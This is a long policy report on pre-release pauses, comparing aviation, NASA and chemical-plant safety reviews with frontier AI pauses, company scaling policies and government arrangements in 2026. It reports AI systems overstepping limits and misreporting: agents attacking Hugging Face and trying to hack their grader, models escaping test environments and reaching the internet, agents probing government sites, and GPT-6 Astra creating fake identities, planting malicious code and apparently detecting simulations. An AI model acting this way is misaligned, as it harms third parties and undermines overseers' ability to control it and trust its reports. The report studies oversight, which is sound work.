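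The second was *Columbia*, which broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven. Insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and punctured the wing. The original design rules did not allow debris to hit the shuttle. But foam had fallen on most flights for which NASA had usable pictures, and managers had come to see it as a maintenance problem. During the flight, engineers asked for images of the wing, but managers dropped the requests. The accident board found that the engineers had again had to prove that the situation was unsafe. The board also described a screen saver that counted down to a space station deadline.

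The board recommended an independent engineering authority that would control technical requirements and waivers and have no responsibility for schedule or cost. NASA gave this role to engineers and safety officials outside each programme's chain of command. In June 2006, its chief engineer and its head of safety both voted against the next shuttle launch because of the risk from foam. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. They did not appeal, because the crew could shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged. The shuttle flew safely in July. The reform had not given the two officials a veto, but this time the head of the agency heard the objection and took public responsibility for overriding it.

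NASA was more cautious in 2024, when thrusters failed on Boeing's Starliner capsule on its way to the space station. Engineers could not show that the thrusters would work on the way back, so NASA brought Starliner home without its crew. The capsule landed safely, but that does not show the decision was wrong.

### A checklist before start-up

Chemical plants in the United States have a more modest rule, which requires a safety review but not a regulator's permission. Under 29 CFR 1910.119(i), an employer must carry out the review before putting a highly hazardous chemical into a new process or one that has changed significantly. The reviewers confirm that the equipment matches its design, that procedures are in place, that workers are trained, and that someone has analysed the hazards and dealt with the results.

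Plants do not have to file these reviews with the government, so good figures on compliance are hard to find. Most of the evidence comes from accidents, which overrepresent failures. In 2005 an explosion during a start-up at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 contractors, who were working in or near trailers beside the unit. BP's policy required a review before the start-up, but the coordinator responsible did not know it applied, and nobody carried one out. The review would have included a check that non-essential workers had left the area. At a Bayer pesticide plant in West Virginia in 2008, staff began restarting a unit before they had finished the review, and an explosion killed two workers.

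A checklist is easy enough to use every time, and it can catch simple mistakes. An AI developer could use one to confirm that the model version it is about to release is the one evaluators tested, and that its safeguards are switched on. The checklist would not reveal an ability that nobody had tested for.

### How much credit certification deserves

Flying is very safe despite the MAX crashes. Airlines worldwide had seven fatal accidents in about 40 million flights in 2024, or roughly one in six million. The next year was deadlier. A collision over Washington killed 67 people in January, and an Air India crash killed 260 in June. But flying has become much safer over the long term. In the United States, deaths per 100 million passengers fell by 95% in the two decades before 2018, according to FAA figures in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Aviation Safety Whistleblower Report*.

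Certification accounts for only part of aviation's safety record. Better pilot training, air traffic control, public crash investigations and systems that warn of mountains or other aircraft have also helped. Airlines in different regions fly the same certified models with very different accident rates. From 2007 to 2016, the European Union banned Lion Air, which operated the first 737 MAX to crash, while other airlines kept flying 737s in Europe.

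The MAX gives a rough idea of what certification normally prevents. It had two fatal crashes in a little over half a million flights, about twenty times the 2024 rate for all airliners. Two crashes are too few for a precise comparison, but they suggest that one serious design flaw can undo decades of safety improvements.

Some proposals would certify AI models in a similar way. Airlines fly the same aircraft models for decades, so investigators have time to find a fault and regulators can order a repair across the fleet. A frontier AI model may be out of date within months, and any flaw in its review should be found before it leads to a catastrophe.

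### Warning signs in an AI review

Evaluators working inside AI companies face the same conflict of interest as the Boeing employees who represented the FAA. An outside team could repeat a sample of their tests without warning and compare the results. It should also help decide which changes count as significant. Otherwise a developer could describe a powerful new ability as a minor update to a model that had already passed, much as Boeing did with MCAS.

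Late results can be a sign of schedule pressure. If the evidence on Larch arrived as late in its 60-day pause as Boeing's safety assessments did in the MAX's certification, the agency would receive it on about day 56. Announcing a launch date before the tests finish is another bad sign, because the evaluators then have to argue for a delay that everyone will notice.

A reversed burden of proof is harder to spot from outside, since it may happen in a single meeting. If a manager asked for proof that Larch's remarks about being tested were a sign of danger, the evaluators probably could not supply it, just as Boisjoly could not quantify the risk from cold seals. A written record of first recommendations, including any that managers reversed, would let the stop authority see what had happened.

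Past releases can also create false confidence. A developer might release five models with the same unexplained test result and see no disaster. Even if each release carried a one in three chance of catastrophe, five in a row would still turn out well about 13% of the time. NASA's top officials did not know that Mulloy had waived the launch constraint six times. An AI developer should therefore report each waiver to someone outside the project, with a running count of how often it has waived the same problem.

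## Frontier models held back so far: what triggered each pause and how it ended

In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of its text generator GPT-2 because it feared misuse. It released larger versions in stages, and the full model that November. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and spent about six months testing and adjusting it before launching it in March 2023. Delays became much more common in 2026. Between April and November, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each restricted or postponed at least one frontier model, OpenAI stopped training twice, and the US government intervened with two companies.

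### Restricted models, April to June

In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which had found serious flaws in widely used software during testing. It gave the model only to a few dozen organisations, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had anything comparable. Anthropic said it needed better safeguards before offering models of this kind to everyone. Most pauses only give time to check a model, but this one also reduced the danger, because attackers with a similar model could no longer exploit any flaw that the early users had fixed.

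By June Anthropic had launched Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and US export controls forced it to take both offline. Export controls limit which foreign people and countries may receive a technology. They are legally binding but poorly suited to safety checks, because a model that can help someone make a pathogen is as dangerous in the US as it is abroad. The models were also withdrawn after release rather than paused before it, which affected customers already using them.

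In the same month, the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to customers approved one by one. Vetting customers helps against misuse but does little about loss of control, because the model could still do something nobody asked for at a reputable, approved bank. OpenAI launched its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, about three months later (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

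### OpenAI's two training pauses

AI agents carry out tasks in many steps with little supervision. In July it emerged that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Ball (2026) summarises Amodei's account in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*. In that account, a swarm of agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the grader scoring their performance. OpenAI responded by stopping the training of its models for two weeks.

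Holding a model back from the public would not have prevented this attack, because the agents were already running inside OpenAI. CyberScoop describes similar incidents over the summer, in which models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and others escaped internal testing environments and in some cases hacked real systems. Ball reports that the attack and AI's growing role in building its own successors persuaded Amodei to call for slower progress. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he argued that companies should improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up.

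OpenAI stopped training its latest models again later that month. On Friday 25 September it disclosed that agents searching US government websites over the summer had gone beyond their instructions, and it paused training within hours, according to Condon (2026) in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. At the Department of Education, agents found developer keys for accessing government data, though they gathered only public information. In a case involving the Securities and Exchange Commission, they took freely available information and posted it elsewhere on the internet. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, instead attributes the pause to an internal model that had got round security safeguards to gain unauthorised access to the internet. Both may have contributed, but the difference matters because the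 agents' conduct calls for clearer limits on what they may do, and the internal model's for stronger containment.

OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and that it expected to have to pause again. This is a release condition of a sort, but only OpenAI could judge whether it had been met. Outsiders could check the incidents more easily than they could check whether OpenAI's computers had stopped training. Both government bodies gave their own accounts of what the agents had done, and the AI evaluator Transluce said that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried, unsuccessfully, to hack the Department of Education's site, though OpenAI had not confirmed this when Condon wrote.

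### GPT-6.1 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon

On 28 September OpenAI said it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. In a statement that Beaumont quoted, Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that ability against unauthorised behaviour.

Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within what the user had authorised and one of whether it reported its own actions accurately. Each fault makes the other more dangerous. For example, an agent asked to book a flight might exceed its authority by paying with a colleague's saved card because the user's own card has expired. If it then reports that the booking went through normally, the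 user has no reason to look for the mistake.

AP reported that OpenAI had delayed the model, while Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, described a cancelled release. The two accounts differ less than they seem to, because OpenAI also said it would build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model and work on the faults. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, about seven weeks after the announcement. The best evidence that the delay helped would be a comparison of the scores of GPT-6, GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 on those two evaluations, preferably with new test cases. Fazl Barez, an Oxford researcher quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, warned that training a model to do better on the tests where a problem appeared may leave the underlying problem in place.

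Comparing a model with its predecessor sets a low standard if the predecessor is also worrying. On the day of OpenAI's announcement, the UK's AI Security Institute published tests of GPT-6 Astra, which had been on sale for weeks. In simulations, the model carried out unauthorised attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models, according to Jackson. It created fake identities to deceive developers, used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews, and put malicious code into open-source projects. The results are harder to interpret because the model often appeared to detect that it was in a simulation. The institute's Robert Kirk still found them concerning, because the model's reasoning was uncertain and it attacked even targets that it had described as real. GPT-6 Astra remained available to customers while OpenAI withheld the worse model from the public.

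Jackson praised OpenAI's decision but called it "incredibly worrying" that the company was the one making it. He expected trailing companies such as Google to have strong incentives to release their models regardless. Soon afterwards, on 30 September, Google instead restricted Gemini 4 Argon to a limited group of users over safety concerns. This was the day after the leading developers signed a set of voluntary commitments at the White House. The restriction does not refute Jackson's argument about incentives, since one cautious decision under intense public attention is weak evidence of what Google would do in a quieter month. Google released another model in the series, Gemini 4 Neon, on 18 November.

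### Anthropic's four measures

On 30 November Amodei described several measures that Anthropic had taken or was about to take, four of which hold back a model in some way. Press reports often conflated these four, but Amodei distinguished between them.

**General release.** Amodei, quoted by CyberScoop, said Anthropic had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect and block attempts to use a model for harm. Anthropic had found that the classifiers fell short of the standard that more capable models need, and this delayed some launches. Of the four cases, only this one is a pre-release pause in the usual sense. Amodei gave no start date in that passage and named no models, so it is unclear how the pause relates to Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic had released on 9 November and which stayed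 available.

Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The main reasons were to protect the model's weights better and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as its developers and users intend. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a LessWrong post, reproduces Amodei's statement. He wrote that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay. Anthropic will extend it if progress by January is unsatisfactory. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that smaller research projects are continuing in the meantime, and that Amodei expects them to recover "some (but far from all)" of the lost time.

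Anthropic also delayed full internal deployment of one frontier model, limiting how staff could use it while the company continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls. Amodei mentioned this delay in one sentence and did not say when it happened or how long it lasted. It is the measure most relevant to an incident like the one at Hugging Face, which began inside an AI developer.

Anthropic has promised that for two weeks after training each model "that advances the frontier of capabilities", it will not use the model for research aimed at making future models more capable (quoted in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). Staff could still use the model for other work during that time. Amodei called the wait an experiment, and the company may lengthen it.

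The 14-day wait is the closest to a standing pause, because it applies to every model that advances the frontier. But it has a fixed length and no stated release condition. If tests turned up something alarming on day 13, researchers could still use the model on day 15 under the promise as Amodei worded it, unless Anthropic separately decided to wait longer. Anthropic also decides which models advance the frontier, and a developer that improves a model in small steps could argue that none of the steps counts.

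Critics doubted that the measures would slow AI much. Häggström, who wants development to stop altogether, wrote that a 14-day wait was so inadequate it nearly left him speechless. He imagined six more generations of Claude models before AI reaches a dangerous level. At 14 days each, the waits would add up to 12 weeks.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, was more positive about the 14-day wait than about the six-week training delay. His group, the AI Futures Project, has a model that forecasts how AI research might speed up. In it, keeping up the wait throughout the period of rapid progress would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. The training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because other research continues in the meantime,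 though Lifland thinks the model slightly understates the effect. These are median results from a model with very uncertain inputs, so the comparison between the two measures is more useful than the exact numbers.

Buying time was only one aim of the delay. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its next model much harder to steal, the delay will have been worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost as soon as they would have without it. Amodei also said that the company had moved dozens of technical staff from capabilities work to alignment and security in recent months, and was moving more than 100 others. Some are among its most senior capabilities leads, according to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). Moving them probably slows Anthropic's progress more than postponing the training run does, and the effect lasts longer.

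### What set off the pauses, and who could lift them

| Case in 2026 | Trigger | Who decided | Length | Release condition | What outsiders could verify | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | Skill at finding software flaws | Anthropic | Unclear | Better safeguards | Repairs to the flaws it found | Mythos 5 by June |
| GPT-5.6, June | Government request | US government and OpenAI | Unclear | Approval of each customer | Which customers said they had access | GPT-6 Astra in September |
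| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | Export controls | US government | Unclear | Compliance with export law | That the models were offline | Version 5.2 of both on 9 November |
| OpenAI training, July | Attack on Hugging Face | OpenAI | Two weeks | Unclear | The attack, but not the halt | A second halt in September |
| OpenAI training, September | Agents on government sites, or a model's unauthorised internet access | OpenAI | Unclear | OpenAI's confidence in added safeguards | Some of the incidents, but not the halt | GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November |
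| GPT-6.1 Astra, 28 September | Poor results on two evaluations | OpenAI | Seven weeks until a successor | OpenAI's own "bar" | That it was not on sale | GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November |
| Gemini 4 Argon, 30 September | Safety concerns | Google | Unclear | Unclear | That the public had no access | Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November |
| Anthropic: general release | Weak misuse classifiers | Anthropic | Open-ended | Better classifiers | Whether new models appeared | Some launches slipped |
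| Anthropic: pretraining | Precaution | Anthropic | At least six weeks | Satisfactory progress on safety and security | Nothing directly | Start planned for January |
| Anthropic: internal use | Unfinished tests and controls | Anthropic | Unclear | More testing, stronger controls | Nothing directly | Unclear |
| Anthropic: research use | Precaution | Anthropic | 14 days per model | None beyond the wait | Nothing directly | An experiment that may grow longer |

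Companies restricted Mythos Preview and GPT-6.1 Astra because of test results, and Anthropic paused general releases after finding its classifiers too weak. In these cases someone noticed a problem before the public had the model, which is the purpose of a pre-release pause. OpenAI paused training twice, each time after its systems had misbehaved. The government intervened twice, over GPT-5.6 and over Fable 5 and Mythos 5, both times in June.

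By late September the president no longer seemed interested in slowing companies down. In the same week that OpenAI stopped training, he told reporters that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes", Condon reports. A company planning a release in 2026 could not have predicted from June's interventions what the government would want in September. With a standing rule, the company would at least have known what to prepare for.

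As far as is publicly known, no rule written beforehand compelled any of the companies to begin its own pauses. Export law did bind Anthropic in June, but it is not a safety test for new models. In the statement AP quoted, Jain did not say where her "bar" lay, though the word suggests a fixed threshold. Amodei was more open, writing that Anthropic had recently decided to "require a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time". The company therefore chose its standard at about the same time as it decided to wait. By contrast, the NRC wrote its criteria for Vogtle's new reactors years before anyone could test them. Anthropic deserves credit for raising its standard when it could have left it alone, but a company that can raise its standard this way can also lower it when a rival is ahead.

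Constantin points out that a few weeks earlier Anthropic had said it met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research. A written rule could have made that finding trigger a pause. Amodei instead presented the training delay as a proactive choice.

Only two of the eleven cases had a fixed length, OpenAI's two weeks in July and Anthropic's 14 days. An open-ended pause has the advantage that no deadline pushes a company to release a model, but outsiders cannot tell when the company has broken its promise. If Anthropic resumed general releases tomorrow and said that its classifiers were now good enough, nobody could use the published wording to show that it had broken its word.

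### What the pauses cost

Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra did OpenAI real but limited harm. The model was supposed to power ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex from October, and OpenAI announced that it was holding it back a day before its annual developer conference. Jackson reports that some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models. Anthropic released Claude Haiku 5.5 in October, then Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 six weeks after OpenAI's announcement. But OpenAI could still sell GPT-6 Astra, and it released its replacement for GPT-6.1 about a week after Fable 5.2 came out. If GPT-6.1 would otherwise have come out in mid-October, OpenAI's customers waited about a month longer for an upgrade.

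Some people suspected that OpenAI had announced the problem to make its models sound impressive. Jackson thinks that talk of danger has helped AI companies in the past, but he saw signs that investors were reacting badly to it by September, which OpenAI would have known. The announcement came a day before AI executives met President Trump in Washington, so OpenAI had some reason to look responsible, but neither possible motive makes the test results less real.

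Anthropic's shares rose by roughly 7% when the market opened after Amodei's announcement, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. The company had been on the stock market for less than two weeks, after raising $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record (Ortutay (2026), *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). One morning's trading is poor evidence that a reputational gain made waiting profitable, as the Larch sum allows it could. Investors may have been reacting to Amodei's plans for regulation, or to rumours that weekend, which Anthropic did not confirm, that the company had used AI to make a breakthrough in defeating encryption. They may also have concluded that a six-week delay would hardly affect revenue, in which case the rise suggests that the pause cost Anthropic little, rather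 than that investors rewarded its caution.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, the delay could use up nearly half of it, though the actual loss should be smaller because some research continues. Rivals also kept developing their models. Constantin notes that the day before the essay appeared, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in Gemini's abilities.

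Anthropic was also under pressure from people who thought it was not cautious enough. Several prominent safety researchers had recently broken with it, and more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading. Days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, had declared that Anthropic was not a safe laboratory. Waiting may therefore have hurt the company less than it would have in a calmer month, because releasing a new model on schedule would have brought more criticism.

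### Pauses and risks that outsiders cannot see

The day Amodei's essay appeared, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether anyone could tell if the training delay was real. Anthropic might have just finished training one generation of models and moved on to the later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another commenter thought a whistleblower would expose a fake pause. That is plausible for a company with many employees who care about safety, but relying on whistleblowers would be a weak basis for a rule covering every developer.

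Anthropic could give a better answer through outside evaluators, who could in principle confirm that pretraining has not begun and that researchers are keeping to the 14-day wait. It has given evaluators including METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture what Amodei calls "employee-like access". Their findings would help the public only if they were free to publish them, including anything Anthropic disliked. In September Amodei acknowledged a weakness in the company's own reports, which run to hundreds of pages. He wrote that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit", a sentence that Ball singles out.

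A limit on internal use is hard to detect from outside the company. Customers could see that GPT-6.1 Astra was missing from ChatGPT, but they could not tell that Anthropic's staff were using one of its models less than planned. If Amodei had left out that one sentence, the case would probably not be in the table. Other companies may have imposed similar limits without telling anyone. OpenAI has been slow to disclose more serious matters. Jackson reports that the company apparently did not tell officials for weeks after its agents accessed Australian government medical data.

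It is even harder to count the times when someone inside a company argued for a pause and lost. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether anyone there wanted to hold back GPT-6 Astra, which later carried out simulated attacks in the UK institute's tests.

The record also does not show how much harm the pauses prevented. Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's in London, supported OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra but told the Science Media Centre that the published information did not show how likely the model was to cause harm. He added that groups of interacting agents can behave in ways that tests of a single agent do not predict. The only way to learn more is to study the model itself, and because OpenAI did not release it, only OpenAI can give anyone access.

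On 24 November, six days before Amodei's essay, Axios reported that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI feared the risks from their companies' unreleased models. Lotz links that report to a wider concern that models' abilities are growing faster than people's ability to control them. Employees can see systems that outsiders cannot test, so their fears deserve some weight, but readers cannot check them and staff disagree among themselves. Lotz also describes a contested view among some Anthropic employees that humanity will safely hand over authority to superintelligent systems. Of the measures in the table, those that stopped or delayed training and those that limited a model's use inside Anthropic come closest to addressing the staff's fears, though outsiders could not directly confirm any of these measures.

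## What company policies and laws now require before release

Written rules about dangerous models existed throughout 2026, but no safety rule required Anthropic, OpenAI or Google to begin the pauses they chose. A dozen developers had published safety policies, the White House reached two voluntary arrangements with the industry, and the European Union, California and China had laws in force. Under most of these policies, arrangements and laws, a company could release a finished model whenever it chose, provided it had completed the required paperwork and judged its own safeguards adequate.

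### If the danger appears, safeguards come first

Under most company policies, the company describes a dangerous ability in advance, tests its models for it, and promises certain safeguards before releasing any model that has it. In OpenAI's policy, as METR quoted it in December 2025, a model reaches the "High" threshold for biology if it gives novices meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI promises not to deploy such a model until the risks are "sufficiently minimized". At the higher "Critical" threshold, where the model could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

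This is a conditional pause with no set length. OpenAI's leaders decide when the risk is low enough, with advice from an internal safety group. The policy itself sets no penalty for breaking it.

Other developers word the promise differently. Meta said "we will stop development" if a model reached its critical threshold and the company could not reduce the risk. At the next threshold down, it promised not to release the model until the risk had fallen. If a Google DeepMind model reaches one of the company's thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, an internal governance body has to accept a safety case before general release.

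xAI, the developer that has since merged into SpaceX, set numerical limits in its August 2025 policy. One required a model to lie in fewer than half of the cases on a test of honesty under pressure. Outsiders can check a number more easily than a phrase like "sufficiently minimized", but a model that lied 49% of the time would pass. xAI also introduced its thresholds and procedures as ones it "may utilize", which hardly commits it to halting anything.

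Amazon promised to apply safeguards "when evaluations demonstrate" that a model has crossed a threshold, so inconclusive tests don't trigger them. Evaluators have to show that the model is dangerous, just as the *Challenger* engineers had to show that the launch was unsafe the night before it.

Six of the twelve policies that METR compared had conditions for halting both development and deployment. Naver, Amazon and xAI had them only for deployment, Magic and NVIDIA only for development, and Cohere for neither. The six include Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which the company has since rewritten.

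### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind, its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in September 2023. The May 2025 version describes the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Under the policy, the company would pause if the safeguards for the next level of danger were not ready in time, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* by GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance.

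On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced that promise. According to Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses*, it now commits to delay only if it has a substantial lead over its rivals and its leaders consider the risk of catastrophe significant. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes further commitments for cases where the company is confident that other developers are taking the same precautions.

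Anthropic's main reason was that one company cannot control the total risk. If Anthropic stopped while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace of development, and Anthropic could no longer do safety research on the best models. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told Transformer that the company had hoped its example would lead to legislation or a treaty, and that neither had happened.

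Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, said another reason for it was that the old commitments put pressure on staff to understate what a model could do. Conditional pauses do have this defect, because a finding of danger stops the launch and the people making the finding work for the company that wants to launch. A standing pause reduces the pressure a little, since release is delayed either way, but a bad result can still make the delay longer.

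Competition from rivals is a stronger argument against pausing training than against delaying a release. A company that stopped training for a year could fall far behind, but one that held back a finished model for a month would probably keep most of its influence. Anthropic's old promise covered both kinds of pause, and the company weakened both. The new promise applies when a developer has a long lead, which is when a delay would hurt it least. The temptation to skip a pause is strongest when rivals are close behind. With the leading US companies as close together as Amodei describes, the condition may seldom be met, and Anthropic decides whether it is.

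Shakeel Hashim, who wrote Transformer's article, objected to Anthropic's statement that it "cannot" make unilateral commitments and thought "will not" was more accurate. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Karnofsky conceded that readers could easily have believed Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that the company was responsible for this impression. Commenters on the original LessWrong post disagreed about whether the promise had ever been unconditional. If careful readers still could not agree on that after more than two years, the promise was a poor basis for predicting what the company would do.

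Anthropic issued five versions of the policy between February and July 2026 and still listed the July version as current on 2 December (Anthropic, 2026).

That version shows what happens when a model crosses a threshold, such as the one for AI that dramatically accelerates AI research. Anthropic considers this threshold met if models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has plausibly helped to double the rate of progress, fitting two years of normal progress into one. If a normal year improved models as much as a ninefold increase in computing power would, a year at the doubled rate would match an 81-fold increase.

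Anthropic said in autumn 2026 that it had met this threshold. The policy therefore requires ambitious security research, logs of all critical AI development, systematic tests of the models' alignment, and a public risk report reviewed by at least one outside expert. None of these measures requires the company to stop. Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry are stricter. Developers would need a strong argument that even a state-backed team could not use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe, but Anthropic does not promise to meet this standard if other developers do not. The recommendations would also let a developer cover a broad category of models with one analysis, so a new model might be released without a fresh check.

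### Clauses that depend on rivals

OpenAI announced in April 2025 that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised first to confirm that the risks had changed, to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Google DeepMind has warned that it may not fully follow its own protocols if other developers do not adopt similar ones. Anthropic's earlier policy also allowed lower safeguards if a rival had already passed a threshold without equivalent protection.

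The baseline a policy uses to measure danger can have the same effect, even if the policy doesn't mention rivals' behaviour. Meta based its thresholds on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic plan. If a competitor had already released a model that could guide someone through making a pathogen, Meta could conclude that its own model with the same ability was under the threshold. A fixed baseline prevents a competitor's release from making a model look safer. OpenAI compares its models with tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind compares some of its models with a world without generative AI.

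Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) warn in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that relative measures could let standards fall across the industry. They work at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates companies' risk management, and scored the same twelve policies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, giving a reason for each score. Under their criteria, a good policy states how much risk the company will accept and commits it to pausing development or deployment if it cannot put the required controls in place.

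Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Most policies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for pausing, and often left unclear who had the final decision or a veto. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and seven of the twelve scored zero on involving internal auditors. Without a stated limit or an independent auditor, an outsider would struggle to show that a company should have paused and did not.

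The scores are low partly because the field is young, but the companies could do better by using existing practices. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a developer adopting the best practices found across the twelve policies would score 54%. In governance, where other industries offer models to follow, that developer would score 75%, compared with a median of 20%.

The study scores the wording of policies, so a company's score may not predict whether it would actually pause. The weights also involve judgement. The highest score went to the version of Anthropic's policy that still contained the promise to pause.

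### Thirty days for the US government

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It directed officials to design a framework under which developers could voluntarily give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners. Those partners may get the model well before its public release.

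The order covers only models designated by the director of the National Security Agency, the US electronic intelligence agency. The director decides partly on the basis of a classified test of hacking ability, so a model that was excellent at designing pathogens but mediocre at hacking could fall outside the order. Because the test is secret, a developer has to ask whether its model is covered.

The order gives the government access but no power to block a release. It sets no standard that a model must meet before release, and it expressly denies officials any authority to create "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Some officials had earlier described the plan as an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. Unlike drug companies, which need the FDA's approval, AI developers would not need anyone's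 approval to release a model.

The May draft had allowed up to 90 days. Some industry officials had wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). In *New AI Executive Order* (2026), Cooper, Cease and colleagues at the law firm Jenner & Block interpret the cut to 30 days as a response to fears in the White House and the industry that the order could lead to regulation. They also note that a company that declined a review could face criticism if its model later proved harmful. The risk of criticism gives developers some reason to take part, but less reason to delay a launch if the reviewers find a problem.

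The administration finished the framework in August but did not publish it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other leading companies had met officials at the White House that week. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the president to release the text. Until he does, outsiders cannot tell whether a developer has followed it.

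The framework may be less voluntary than it looks. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that it works as licensing in practice. After June's export controls on Anthropic's models, a developer that refused a review would have reason to worry about how the government would respond. That pressure gives the government influence over developers but sets no standard for their models to meet, and the government could use it against a safe model as easily as a dangerous one.

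### The White House accord

The second arrangement has a wider scope and no review period. On 29 September six companies joined the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's term for AI. The heads or senior executives of NVIDIA, xAI and Meta signed it, as did those of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

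1. The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, including dangers from hacking, biology and chemistry.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

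Because the accord covers training, it also applies to internal use. But the auditor assesses the company's controls in general and does not approve individual models for release, so a developer could launch a model before the audit is finished.

The accord creates no legal duties, though it leaves open the possibility of turning its measures into law. Trump called it "morally binding", and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as telling the companies to police themselves. Amodei signed it and told reporters that it was only "a start".

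It originally had no dates either. On 3 December the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to the Reuters report *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* in The Jerusalem Post. They will only "aim" to hold the board meeting by then. Stan (2026) adds in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. By February, outsiders should be able to see whether each company has hired an auditor. Each company decides whether a bad audit would stop a release.

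Anthropic's employee-like access for outside evaluators goes further than the accord requires. Evaluators can see unreleased models and unfinished work, and can watch internal use. But they have no veto, and the company can ask them to leave.

Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and approve its choice of reviewers, according to Anthropic (2026). The Trust has some formal independence, and its trustees elect most of the company's board. Its approval power makes it harder for Anthropic to choose a friendly reviewer, but the reviews are still only advisory.

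### The European Union

The EU's AI Act is binding, and its duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025. The strictest apply to models with "systemic risk". The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has this risk. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level, test the model, reduce its risks, secure it against theft and report serious incidents.

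A code of practice published in July 2025 sets out how to comply with the EU AI Act. Signing it is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show another way that it does.

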